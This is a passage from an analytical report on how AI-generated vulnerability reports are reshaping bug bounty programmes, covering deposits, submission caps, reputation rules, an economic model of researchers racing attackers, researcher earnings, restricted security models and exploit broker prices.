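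With a deposit of D, the sender earns the reward R with probability p, loses D otherwise, and pays the writing cost c either way. Sending makes money on average when

p > (c + D) ÷ (R + D)

With a $500 reward, a $5 writing cost and a $50 deposit that is lost if the report is rejected, a sender profits on average only if the chance of acceptance is above $55 ÷ $550, or 10 percent. Without the deposit, the threshold is 1 percent.

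In the earlier example of a programme with ten flaws to find, people sent 1,000 reports before the average report stopped making money. With the deposit they stop at 100, so the valid rate rises from 1 to 10 percent and the owner's bill for checking falls from $100,000 to $10,000. The deposit also gives senders a stronger reason to check their own work. If a suspected flaw has a 10 percent chance of being real, checking it before submitting saves the sender $49.50 on average, up from $4.50. A sender can escape a bad reputation by opening a new account, but that doesn't recover a lost deposit.

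A fixed deposit matters less as rewards grow. With a $10,000 reward, the $50 deposit raises the break-even chance only to about 0.5 percent, and restoring the 10 percent threshold would take a deposit of about $1,100.

Deposits also deter people whose reports the owner would want. Suppose a researcher suspects a subtle flaw but has only a 5 percent chance of being right. Without a deposit, the researcher gains $20 on average by submitting the report. With one, the researcher loses $27.50 on average and so doesn't submit it. If the flaw could do $50,000 of harm, the owner's expected harm is $2,500, so it would be worth spending $100 to check the report. The researcher has no financial reason to consider that harm because the owner bears it.

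A $50 deposit is also much harder for some researchers to afford than for others. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) point out in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* that deposits are a greater burden for people without ordinary bank accounts.

The refund terms determine how much a deposit harms honest researchers. Cantina, another platform for blockchain software, keeps the deposit only when it judges a report to be low-effort or AI-generated. It refunds reports rejected for ordinary reasons, such as being out of scope. Suppose Cantina's staff misjudge one in twenty of a careful researcher's rejected reports, but recognise four in five low-effort or AI-generated ones. With a $50 deposit, the careful researcher needs only a 1.5 percent chance of success, while someone sending low-effort or AI-generated reports needs 8.3 percent. The rule depends on the staff's judgement, and as written it could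 also penalise a careful person whose honest mistake came from an AI tool.

The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has the harshest version of these rules. Its form requires researchers to destroy a small amount of cryptocurrency before they can submit a report, and the foundation gives no refunds, even to those who find real flaws.

### Caps on reports

A cap stops people from profiting by sending large numbers of reports that are unlikely to be valid, though it makes no single report more expensive. In October 2025, Immunefi, a large bounty platform for blockchain projects, began limiting new researchers to one report every 24 hours until they earn their first reward. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* allows a new account one report awaiting review at a time and six a week in paid programmes. The limits last at least seven days and end once the account's accuracy exceeds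 50 percent. Programme owners accepted 49 percent of XBOW's decided reports on HackerOne, so even a well-funded company might have remained subject to such a limit, unless Bugcrowd counts duplicates as accurate.

Established Bugcrowd accounts may have five open reports at once, according to Bugcrowd's *Submission Limits for MBB Programs*, and researchers with a strong record have no limit. A report counts as open until it leaves the "new" and "triaged" states, so researchers subject to the limit can submit fewer reports when program owners are slow to process them. With a limit of five, a researcher can submit about 130 reports a year if each stays open for two weeks, or about 30 if each stays open for two months.

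Caps on reports work badly when one submitter has many real findings. In June 2026, Apple limited the number of open reports and added a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario, a small security start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. The limit blocked its reports, including one on a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac.

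Apple says researchers can easily ask for a higher limit. But it was in contact with Bynario only after the *Financial Times* published the story, although Bynario had reported eight vulnerabilities the year before and Apple had patched one of them. At Bugcrowd's newcomer rate of six a week, submitting 50 findings would take more than eight weeks.

### Track records

Many programmes on HackerOne set their limits by a score called signal, the average number of reputation points that a researcher's reports have earned over the past year. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* lets an owner choose a minimum between −1.0 and 7.0. If every report ends as either resolved (+7 points) or not applicable (−5), each minimum corresponds to a valid rate:

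| Minimum signal | Valid rate needed |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 33% |
| 0.0, the usual default | 42% |
| 1.0 | 50% |
| 3.0 | 67% |

These thresholds are easier to meet in practice because a report closed as informative scores zero. A researcher with one resolved report and three informative ones averages 1.75 and passes a minimum of 1.0, although only one of the four reports led to a fix.

Researchers below the minimum get three trial reports in total for all the programmes whose requirements they miss. If any of their reports is triaged or resolved, they get all three back. Otherwise they get them back 90 days after the third. Someone who sends only slop can therefore send about a dozen trial reports a year from one account. The rule also blocks many beginners. A beginner with a one in four chance of success on each report has a 42 percent chance of using up all three without a success.

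The Node.js project set a minimum HackerOne signal of 1.0 in January 2026. On 19 February it stopped accepting reports through HackerOne from new researchers with no signal, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). These researchers can still contact the security team on Slack, but they have to find the right person and message them privately.

GitHub went further and pays according to the researcher's record. GitHub (2026) split its programme on 27 July into a public part, with a signal requirement, and a permanent invitation-only part for what it calls VIP researchers. A researcher qualifies for the VIP programme through any one of four routes:

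| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Findings needed to qualify | Extra a VIP would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 | $5,250 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 | $22,000 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 | $30,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 | $20,000 or more |

The last column shows how much less newcomers earn than a VIP would for the same flaws, which is in effect an entry fee. Newcomers forgo the least money if they qualify as VIPs by finding seven minor flaws, although GitHub says it wants fewer and deeper reports. The pay gap also gives a newcomer who finds a high-severity flaw a reason to let a VIP submit it and share the $20,000, unless GitHub can tell who found it.

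Google's price changes in 2026 mostly depended on how hard a flaw was to find, but GitHub now pays proven researchers more for the same flaw. That makes sense if their reports are more likely to be real, because GitHub then spends less on checking for each valid report. If checking a report costs $100, GitHub spends $200 per valid report from a researcher who is right half the time and $2,000 from one who is right 5 percent of the time. The $1,800 difference could explain the whole $750 price gap for low-severity flaws, but only about a third of the $5,500 gap for medium-severity flaws and little of the $15,000 gap for high-severity flaws. GitHub presumably also wants to keep its best researchers.

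### Identity checks and bans

Caps and track records fail if one person can open many accounts. In March 2026 Bugcrowd began requiring proof of identity from accounts with ten or more invalid reports. In May it extended this to everyone submitting to a paid programme, because people were using new accounts to avoid penalties and spread out their reports. Bugcrowd also requires people to submit every report through a browser, with a test that the sender is human, so a fully autonomous agent can't file one. HackerOne made identity checks compulsory for paid programmes between July and September, according to Lee. Both platforms leave unpaid disclosure programmes open to people who don't want to identify themselves.

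An identity check takes the same effort however many reports a person sends. If that effort is worth $40, it adds four cents per report for someone who sends 1,000 reports and $40 for someone who has found a single flaw. By itself, the check therefore most burdens the incidental researchers who made up the majority in Google's records. Its value is in making the other rules work, since someone who must prove their identity can't easily start again with a clean record. It also shuts out anyone who needs to stay anonymous and, as Oyama and colleagues note, people in some countries.

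Lee reports that submissions to HackerOne rose 22 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while the platform was introducing identity checks. The ratio of good reports to bad improved, but HackerOne also began closing many reports automatically in those months, so the effect of the checks is unclear.

Bans are the oldest of these responses to AI-written reports. Immunefi was rejecting reports written with ChatGPT by January 2023, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto White Hat Platform Immunefi Banned 15 ChatGPT-Generated Bug Reports. Here's Why* (2023). In its guide for newcomers, Immunefi says it treats all AI-written reports as spam and instantly bans people who submit them, on the grounds that ChatGPT can't analyse smart contracts. That reason is out of date. Curl had not yet seen a valid report found with AI's help when it announced instant bans for slop in May 2025, but it had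 three by December.

Newer rules mostly punish people for submitting reports they haven't checked. Bugcrowd permanently bans accounts that send reports in bulk in the hope that some will pay. It also reviews any account with ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend it for 30 days if the sender used AI or automation without checking the results. The chance that any given ten reports in a row are all invalid is 6 percent for a researcher with a 25 percent valid rate and 60 percent for one with a 5 percent valid rate.

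Apple may stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly send ineligible ones, such as reports of AI-reported flaws that nobody validated. Anyone with more than two such pauses may permanently lose access to the programme. During a pause, Apple still considers a report that captures the relevant Target Flag or comes with a complete virtual copy of the system that demonstrates the flaw. This exception lets a person with a bad record still report a serious flaw without creating much work for Apple.

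### Genuine reports turned away

Bounty programs that require proof of exploitation can reject real flaws that nobody can safely demonstrate. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys, reported private keys that belonged to valid website certificates. Anyone with such a key may be able to impersonate the website and intercept its visitors' traffic. In every case that went through a bounty platform, the triage staff asked for proof that the leak could be exploited. Proving it would have meant attacking real users. Oyama and colleagues write that triage staff closed reports of this kind as "informative", which pays nothing.

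GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked keys, so it has an interest in others taking such leaks seriously. But an owner can check whether a key matches its own certificate without attacking anyone. A rule that accepted a match as proof would keep out invented reports and let through reports of real leaked keys. Immunefi similarly requires researchers to demonstrate flaws on a private copy of the blockchain, because a test on the real one could damage a project or show thieves how to rob it.

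Wrongful rejections can also discourage later reports. If triage staff wrongly reject one in five of the reports that should be paid, the researcher in the earlier payoff example makes an average of $40 per report instead of $100. Researchers may then leave even though the advertised reward is unchanged.

### A race between researchers and attackers

Oyama and colleagues built a model to estimate what owners lose when researchers leave. It extends a model from *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024). In that model, the owner first chooses a release date and separate rewards for severe and minor flaws. Expert researchers, less skilled researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search. The less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws, and attackers look only for severe ones.

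Oyama and colleagues consider the case where experts, like attackers, concentrate on severe flaws, so both race for the same ones. The owner pays only for the first valid report. If an attacker exploits a flaw before anyone reports it, the owner discovers and patches it, and no researcher can earn the reward.

In a market with n experts and m attackers, each expert's chance of reaching a severe flaw first is

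P = (s − 1) × e ÷ (s × [(n − 1) × e + m × a])

where s = n + m, e is the effort of each expert and a is the effort of each attacker. The square brackets contain the total effort of the expert's rivals, so P falls as more people join. The expert's payoff is

payoff = K × P × (B + r) − ½ × w × e²

where K is the chance that a severe flaw remains in the released software, B is the reward, r is the value of the reputation gained and w sets the cost of effort. Attackers make the same calculation with their illicit gain in place of B + r. Gal-Or and colleagues found that a higher reward for severe flaws helps researchers win more of these races, and that an owner with well-chosen rewards does better than one with no programme.

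Oyama and colleagues extend their model by adding a cost of taking part and a cost of reading reports. Researchers join until the last one's payoff equals the participation cost F. When a platform's rules raise F, researchers leave until the reduced competition raises the payoff to the new F. Attackers don't file reports, so the rules don't raise their costs.

The owner's cost then has three parts:

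owner's cost = harm from attacks + rewards paid + β × n × e

The last part is the cost of triage. Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports is proportional to the experts' total search effort, n × e. The triage burden, β, combines the number of reports per unit of effort with the cost of processing them.

In their main example there are ten attackers, the reward stays at 20.46, and each severe flaw that attackers use costs the owner 30. These units are abstract, not dollars. The participation cost rises by about a third, from 0.1285 to 0.1750. Some of the figures below follow from the numbers in the paper:

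| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Effort per researcher | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Each researcher's chance of reaching a severe flaw first | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Severe flaws that researchers reach first | 44% | 20% |
| Severe flaws that attackers reach first | 58% | 81% |
| Harm from attacks | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Rewards paid | 4.5 | 2.1 |

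The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because the original model uses an approximation. Oyama and colleagues chose the participation costs to produce the fall from 25.8 researchers to 8.8, so it is not a forecast.

Harm from attacks rises by about 3.6 and rewards fall by about 2.4, which leaves the owner worse off by 1.177 if triage costs nothing. But total effort falls by 5.575, and each unit of reduced effort saves the owner β in triage. The rule therefore helps the owner only if β exceeds 1.177 ÷ 5.575, or about 0.211. At a β of 0.4, the owner's total cost falls from 16.8 to 15.7.

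The remaining researchers as a group find fewer than half as many severe flaws as before, but a platform could easily miss this damage. Each remaining researcher faces fewer rivals, works harder and wins 36 percent more often, so success rates and average earnings look better.

Owners lose more from the same rule when a successful attack does more harm. If triage is free, the loss is 0.51 at 10 units of harm, 1.18 at 30 and 11.01 at 100. The threshold also rises, from 0.118 to 0.849. But at 100 units every expert leaves after the rule change, so the loss of 11.01 is the difference between having a programme and having none.

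### When owners reset their rewards

These results assume that the owner keeps its reward fixed when the rules change. If the owner chooses the best reward each time, the rule never helps in the main example. An owner that wants fewer reports can lower its reward, which reduces the number of researchers and also saves money. The rule reduces the number of researchers by making participation more expensive, which gives the owner no additional benefit.

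At a triage burden of 0.2, the owner's best response to the rule is to raise its reward from 17.3 to 19.7. This keeps 42 percent of the researchers, whereas the old reward would keep none, but it leaves the owner's total cost at 14.99, up from 14.56 without the rule. This increase shrinks as the burden grows and reaches zero at about 0.302. Above that burden, the best reward is too low to attract any researchers, so the programme effectively closes.

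The one exception is when researchers take part even at zero reward. The owner then can't lower the reward any further, so a rule can still help. This looks much like the situation of curl, which pays nothing but still receives many reports. Oyama and colleagues concede that AI tools, not rewards, caused the recent surge, so real owners have less control over the number of reports than owners in the model do.

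Owners can judge a rule without the model's units by comparing what they saved on triage and rewards with the number of valid severe reports they lost. At worst, attackers will use every flaw that researchers no longer report. Suppose a rule saves $60,000 a year and valid severe reports drop from 20 to 17. If each successful attack would cost $15,000, the greatest possible loss is $45,000, so the rule helped. If each would cost $50,000, the greatest possible loss is $150,000, and the comparison can't show whether the rule helped, because attackers might never find those three flaws.

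Oyama and colleagues calculate that an owner in their example could detect the drop in reports after about 13 recorded events, but that detecting the rise in breaches would take far longer, about 112 events.

### The missing worthless reports

The model contains no worthless reports. Every report comes from an expert's genuine search and costs the same to process, so the owner in the model gains nothing from deterring worthless reports, which is the main purpose of these rules. Oyama and colleagues call this the deeper omission and suggest that the rules may have lasted because they provide value that the model leaves out.

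An owner who receives many worthless reports could therefore gain from a rule that is harmful in the model. Suppose a rule stops 900 worthless reports a year that cost $100 each to check, but also drives away researchers who would have reported two severe flaws. The owner saves $90,000, so the rule pays unless those two reports would together have prevented more than $90,000 of harm. Many small programmes would accept that trade, while a bank or the maker of a popular browser might not.

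The threshold also depends on how often attackers win the race. In the main example they reach most of the severe flaws first, although studies find that attackers exploit only a few percent of published vulnerabilities. When Oyama and colleagues reduced the attackers' gain so that attackers won between 5 and 50 percent of races, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. At a burden of 0.2, the rule then helps the owner instead of hurting it. The threshold would also be lower if attackers and researchers mostly found different flaws. The model covers a single owner and platform, whereas real researchers can move to another programme.

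Oyama and colleagues would prefer a filter that removes only worthless reports, because it saves the same triage work without driving anyone away. The AI filters that owners use for triage still reject some genuine reports, which gives researchers who expect this another reason not to take part.

Another approach is to reward researchers for checking their own work. *Banishing misaligned incentives for validating reports in bug-bounty platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models invalid reports and what they cost owners to process. Its proposal lets each researcher choose how much checking is worthwhile, unlike a single rule for everyone. The model has no attackers, so it can't be used to measure the harm when researchers leave.

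A bonus for accuracy can work like a deposit that the programme owner funds. Suppose a researcher with a clean record earns an extra $50 on the next valid report, but loses that bonus after one false report. A false report then costs the researcher up to $50, without anyone paying in advance. GitHub's VIP rewards and OpenAI's loyalty levels may have some of this effect. But someone with a new account has no bonus to lose, so a programme open to newcomers still needs a proof requirement, a deposit or a cap for their first few reports.

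## What changes for the researchers

A newcomer who faces a deposit or a cap also has more rivals than a few years ago, and often a smaller reward. Over the same period, AI tools have made searching cheaper. The payoff formula, v × f × R − C, helps to work out whether a researcher gains or loses overall, which depends mostly on what they look for.

### A beginner, a specialist and a firm

Take three invented researchers. A beginner looks for routine flaws on websites. A specialist looks for business-logic flaws and at first spends 20 hours on each report, at $100 an hour. A firm runs agents across thousands of targets and sends 10,000 reports a year. The lower half of the table starts with conditions before capable agents and adds one change at a time:

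| Per report | Beginner | Specialist | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is valid | 30% | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that a valid report is first | 50%, then 20% | 80%, then 70% | 70%, then 40% |
| Reward | $400, then $150 | $5,000 | $400, then $150 |
| Cost | $40, then $10 | $2,000, then $1,200 | $80, then $30 |
| **Payoff before** | $20 | $1,200 | $60 |
| With cheaper search | $50 | $2,000 | $110 |
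| And more duplicates | $14 | $1,600 | $50 |
| And lower routine rewards | −$1 | $1,600 | $0 |

The beginner's costs fall by three quarters, but so do the costs of everyone else who runs the same tools on the same websites. As in the model by Oyama and colleagues, the gain from any saving that others can copy should disappear as more people join.

The beginner's income also becomes less regular. The chance that a report earns money drops from 15 to 6 percent, so for someone who sends ten reports a month, the chance of earning nothing in a given month rises from 20 to 54 percent.

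The specialist gains because few people can do the same work and owners still pay well for it. This may not last, because by September 2026 agents were already breaking security rules specific to individual Android apps. If they become good at this, the specialist's position will start to resemble the beginner's.

The firm used to make $600,000 a year, not counting the pay of the engineers who built its system, and now it makes nothing. Sending more reports doesn't help because the average one earns zero. XBOW, whose bug hunting also lost money, turned to testing customers' software. Customers pay for a test even if somebody else has already reported the flaws it finds.

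Slower triage doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects all three. Bugcrowd lets a new account have only one report awaiting review, so a beginner who waits a week for each verdict can send one report a week. If 30 percent of the beginner's reports are valid, that limit would probably stay in place. The specialist sends few reports and, with a good record, goes to the front of the queue. The firm can wait but has to finance the delay. On its original $1.4 million a year in rewards, waiting 60 days longer would tie up about $230,000.

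### Earnings before capable agents

Three studies looked closely at researchers' earnings and effort, but all their data come from before agents could find flaws by themselves.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues examined rewards in 35 public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). They calculated a researcher's expected payoff at the kth flaw by multiplying the probability of finding that flaw by the total reward for k flaws. Within one programme, the probability falls roughly as k^−1.85 and the total reward grows as k^1.40, so the expected payoff falls as k^−0.45. By the tenth flaw it is about 35 percent of its value at the first. For a researcher who works across all the programmes, the expected payoff grows as k^0.19 and is about 55 percent higher at the tenth flaw than at the first. These figures leave out the cost of searching, which Maillart and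 colleagues couldn't observe.

Their explanation is that each person brings a particular set of skills and habits of thought to a piece of software, and finds few more bugs after applying them. Researchers therefore do better by moving to another programme, and new ones give them a reason to. The rate of discovery falls to about a third of its first-week level by a programme's sixteenth week. In the study's simplest regression, each programme launched in a given month was associated with 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. In Wang and colleagues' data, few researchers moved between Google's programmes, probably because the software differs so much.

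The COVID-19 pandemic showed what happens when many people arrive at once. Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues (2024), in *The simple economics of an external shock to a bug bounty platform*, compared March to May of each year in Bugcrowd's own records, including its private programmes:

| March to May | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 21,157 | 53,098 | 30,955 |
| Valid reports, including duplicates | 9,525 | 25,864 | 10,195 |
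| Paid reports | 3,444 | 4,232 | 3,821 |
| Share of valid reports that were paid | 36% | 16% | 37% |
| Average reward per valid report | about $360 | $122 | $319 |

Valid reports rose 172 percent, while the number of different flaws that owners paid for rose only 23 percent, about as much as the year before. Most newcomers could enter only public programmes, where the chance that a valid report earned money fell to 7 percent. In private programmes it was still 37 percent.

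A year later, the people who had joined during the lockdown sent 89 percent fewer reports. Earlier groups had cut back by 43 to 62 percent in their second year. The newcomers may have left because the work paid badly or because employers were hiring again, but we can't tell which from the data.

Zrahia and colleagues argue in a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, that owners missed an opportunity. Researchers would have found more than twice as many different flaws if enough new programmes had opened to keep the paid share at its usual level.

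Researchers also care about more than money. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, had 159 researchers rate what they valued and interviewed 24 people. Money ranked first among the benefits, followed by learning and enjoyment, while reputation ranked second to last. The worst problem was slow or missing replies, followed by disappointing verdicts, and duplicate reports ranked fourth.

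Of the 115 respondents who gave their yearly income from bounties, 33 made less than $1,000, another 57 made less than $30,000, and only 12 made $75,000 or more. These figures probably overstate what researchers in general earn, because the team recruited mainly people whose reports HackerOne or Bugcrowd had published. In the interviews, five people said that uncertain income kept them from hunting full time.

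### What may carry over

Dilution is the 2020 finding most likely to apply today, because it follows from the rule that only the first report earns money. It could last longer this time, since people eventually went back to their jobs, while agents can keep searching. The share of valid reports rose slightly in 2020, from 45 to 49 percent, so the extra reports owners received were mostly duplicates. Today they receive both duplicates and low-quality AI-generated reports.

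Moving to new programmes probably pays less than it did in 2016. Positive Technologies' *Bug bounty programs under AI pressure* (2026) summarises a podcast whose hosts say that most simple flaws are already fixed by the time a programme launches. Agents can also reach whatever remains within hours of launch.

Maillart and colleagues found that twice as many researchers discovered about 2.1 times as many flaws. They took this as evidence that researchers complement each other. But if many researchers run the same few models, each new researcher adds fewer new flaws.

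Researchers put a low value on reputation in 2020, but that may also have changed. A good record now brings faster triage at Bugcrowd and HackerOne, and up to four times the reward at GitHub.

### Payout records

Payout records show growth in what owners paid. HackerOne's chief executive wrote in Infosecurity Magazine that researchers earned more than $47 million through its platform in the first half of 2026. *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this was 26 percent more than a year earlier and that growth sped up in the third quarter.

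These figures imply payouts of about $37 million in the first half of 2025. Combined with HackerOne's annual totals, they also imply about $44 million in the second half of 2024 and $42 million in the second half of 2025. If HackerOne counted the same payments each time, all of the growth in its latest reporting year came after January 2026, when better models arrived and submissions jumped.

Total payouts can rise without the typical researcher earning more. HackerOne's chief executive says the growth isn't evenly shared and easy findings pay less, but the company hasn't published the distribution. Google's total payments rose 45 percent in 2025, while the number of people it paid rose only 13 percent. A few very large awards could account for much of that gap.

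### Survey answers

Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026) draws on more than 2,000 survey responses. Of those surveyed, 82 percent said they use AI in their work, up from 64 percent in 2023, and experienced researchers were slightly more likely to say so. In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague says that nearly 90 percent of HackerOne's researchers use frontier models.

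Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) includes a more direct measure. Wordfence, which sells security for WordPress websites, asks researchers to declare on each report whether they used AI. The share of reports declaring AI use rose from 16 percent in late November 2025 to about 66 percent by April 2026. Wordfence pays the same either way, so researchers have no financial reason to lie. But this is a share of reports, not of researchers, so a few people who submit many AI-assisted reports could raise it considerably.

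In HackerOne's 2026 survey of 408 active researchers, 68 percent said AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher bounties, and 72 percent named business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. But HackerOne's payouts per valid report barely changed in the year to June 2026. Researchers may have moved to harder flaws less than they reported, or an increase in low-bounty reports may have held down the average.

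Few of the researchers HackerOne surveyed in 2025, before the 2026 models came out, expected to lose their work to AI. Williams reports that 12 percent thought AI would replace them, and 43 percent saw hackbots mainly as tools for finding simpler flaws.

### Flaws in AI products

Some researchers have moved to testing software that contains AI models. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* found that 19 percent of surveyed researchers worked on such systems in 2025, up from 9 percent in 2024. The work includes prompt injection against companies' AI assistants.

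Valid reports about AI products grew 210 percent in the year to June 2025, according to Williams. HackerOne later reported growth of 222 percent over the two years to June 2026. If both figures use the same method, reports more than tripled in the first year and grew only about 4 percent in the second. HackerOne may have changed its definition, but the two-year figure is weak evidence that the field is still growing fast.

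### Specialising, automating and leaving

Miller's *Why the Best Researchers Are Thriving in the Age of AI* profiles a 24-year-old researcher known as Hacktus. He left a job as a waiter at nineteen, earned $8,000 from part-time bug hunting in his first year and $100,000 in the next, and passed $1 million after four years. He has agents map unfamiliar code, which takes them about fifteen minutes instead of the three or four hours it used to take him. He handles exploitation and business-logic flaws himself. He still has months with no income.

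HackerOne published the profile as marketing, and only 77 people have earned more than $1 million in the platform's history, but the numbers are still informative. Hacktus has reported more than 1,500 valid flaws, earning an average of roughly $670 for each, well below HackerOne's average bounty. His income came from steady volume, and it will be harder to sustain if rewards for ordinary flaws keep falling.

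Automation alone has worked less well for others. SecurityWeek reports that Cassim Khouani, a top-30 researcher on the platform YesWeHack, had Claude search overnight. It found ten flaws, but half were duplicates and the rest took weeks to get through triage because the programme's queue had grown too long.

*The bug bounty market is bifurcating* describes seven flaws that received CVE numbers and earned its writer $96 in total, about $14 each. Some of the plugins' maintainers had fixed the flaw before any triager opened the report.

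It is harder to measure how many researchers leave, because surveys of active researchers miss those who have left. Lower rewards do seem to drive some away. Williams reports that 73 percent of programmes that cut their rewards received fewer valid reports, and 50 percent received fewer critical ones. But some of these programmes may have cut rewards because their software had fewer flaws left to find. Turnover was already high in Bugcrowd's records for 2017 to 2020, when more than 70 percent of each year's newcomers were gone by their second year.

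### Losing the easy flaws

Beginners have trained on easy flaws. They find one, earn a little money and some reputation points, and use the points to get into private programmes with fewer rivals. If agents find those flaws first, beginners may never build the record that platforms now demand. Nine of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed already said that programmes don't take researchers seriously without a reputation, which only valid reports can build. HackerOne's chief executive accepts that reports from people with weak records now wait longer, and says this is right only if a talented newcomer can still move up quickly.

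Beginners still appear to be joining bug bounty platforms. According to IT Brew, just over half of Bugcrowd's researchers are aged 18 to 24, and people under 18 are among the fastest-growing groups. But these figures only describe who joins, and Zrahia and colleagues showed that a platform can gain thousands of newcomers while the chance of being paid falls sharply.

People can learn without being the first to find an easy flaw. Eighteen of the 24 people whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed learned by reading other researchers' published reports, and an AI model can now explain those reports and the code behind them. Positive Technologies also notes that the same tools widen the opportunities for training. Some valuable flaws take little technical skill to find. A friend of Hacktus with no security background found a significant one by working out what a system was for and then using it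 in a way nobody intended.

Thacker, a bug hunter, expects demand for skilled people to rise because AI is producing so much new code. Hackbots may take the easiest flaws, but the number of moderately difficult ones keeps growing, and he expects companies to hire hunters to help find them. That would be good for people who are already skilled, but it doesn't explain how a beginner would earn anything while learning.

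Most newcomers to Google's bug bounties found no real flaw even before AI agents could compete with them. The loss is therefore greatest for the minority who would have succeeded and relied on small rewards to keep going. Unpaid disclosure programmes still offer them practice, but they award points, which don't help a student who needs an income.

### Restricted models

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Restricted models can be much more capable than others. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's systems by itself, according to Computing. Mythos Preview was far better than the earlier Opus 4.6 at writing Firefox exploits. The gap matters most for the hardest flaws, where owners such as Google pay their highest rewards for a complete exploit.

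Restrictions on a model can hurt even researchers who never needed it. Suppose an owner with access to a restricted model finds half of the flaws that the specialist in the table would have been first to report. The specialist's chance of being first falls from 70 to 35 percent, and the payoff falls from $1,600 to $200. Giving the specialist the same model would cut the cost of searching, but the owner would still have a head start and the source code.

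Wordfence's founder, Mark Maunder, is more hopeful. He argues that independent researchers can combine ordinary models, send each task to whichever handles it best, and train small open models on records of successful searches. None of this costs the billions of dollars needed to build a frontier model. Wordfence says it gets impressive results from such combinations, though it doesn't publish measurements.

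Other evidence partly supports this. The software around the model made a large difference in the comparison by Lu, Chen and colleagues, and Bynario found its macOS flaws with ChatGPT. Researchers who work on targets whose owners haven't scanned them with a restricted model may also lose very little.

Researchers who can buy a strong model may still be unable to use it for this work because of its safeguards, as happened with GPT-6 Astra in the test by Yang and colleagues. Cost also limits access, since few individuals could pay for a search as large as OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel.

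The effect of AI companies' restrictions on their strongest models depends on how soon generally available models catch up and on whether the companies give independent researchers access. If they choose researchers by track record, as bounty platforms increasingly do, established researchers will get the strongest tools first, and beginners will have to build a record without them.

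## Exploit buyers and rediscovery

A researcher who dislikes what a software owner pays can sometimes sell to an exploit broker instead. Brokers buy ways of breaking into software and resell them, mostly to governments, without telling the owner.

An owner needs enough information from a researcher to fix a flaw, while a broker's customer needs an attack that works on real devices and that nobody else knows about. Such an attack is usually an exploit chain, which combines several flaws into a reliable way into a target. Pesoli and colleagues write that the highest prices go to chains that work remotely, need no action by the victim, rarely fail and are hard to detect.

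When a software owner buys a flaw, it fixes it, which makes the flaw useless to a broker's customers. Brokers are therefore paying partly for secrecy. In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Ellis (2026) distinguishes between a defect, a building block for an exploit, a complete exploit chain and lasting access to a target. Each has its own price, and Ellis attributes much of the confusion about this market to people treating them as one product.

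### Advertised prices

Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, published a price list in 2024 with a total budget of $30 million. It offered $5 million to $7 million for an exploit chain that can take over an iPhone without the user clicking anything. That is up to 6,400 times HackerOne's average bounty of $1,090, though most of those bounties paid for a description of an ordinary flaw.

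Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, allows a fairer comparison because contestants must also show a working attack on an up-to-date product. The contest's organiser passes the flaws to the product's maker. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* lists prizes from 2023 and 2024 alongside Crowdfense's offers:

| Target | Top contest prize | Crowdfense's offer | Offer ÷ prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of a phone | $250,000 | $5 million to $7 million | 20 to 28 |
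| Chrome on a desktop computer | $200,000 | $1.5 million | 7.5 |
| Escape from a VMware virtual machine | $250,000 | $500,000 | 2 |
| Home router | $25,000 | $50,000 | 2 |
| Full control of Windows from an ordinary account | $90,000 | $100,000 | 1.1 |

The price gap is very large for phones, large for Chrome and small for the rest. The phone gap shrinks to roughly threefold when measured against the makers' own top bounties, $1.5 million at Google and $2 million at Apple, though the required attacks are not identical.

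TrendAI, which runs Pwn2Own, argues that exploits for routers and firewalls are underpriced because one such device can open a whole company network to a spy. But an exploit's price also depends on how hard it is to replace. If many people can find a flaw in a cheap router, a buyer has no reason to pay more for an exploit, however useful it is.

### Offers and actual sales

Brokers' advertised prices are as weak a guide to actual payments as owners' advertised maximums. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its offer for phone exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million in one step, citing high demand. Security Affairs quotes Crowdfense as offering $10,000 to $9 million for complete chains and other exclusive capabilities, and a proportional price for partial ones.

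The newest offer is also the least credible. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in July that IRIS C2 was advertising payouts of $10,000 to $7 million. Its operators are two convicted felons with a history of creating fake intelligence companies, and a contracting database listed no direct government contracts for the company.

The best evidence on actual sales is older. For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) interviewed people who made and sold exploits. Most exploits sold to governments went for $50,000 to $100,000, and prices rarely reached $1 million. Some sellers said that people in the trade often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them. Others said they charged far more than the public lists, so published prices can be too high or too low.

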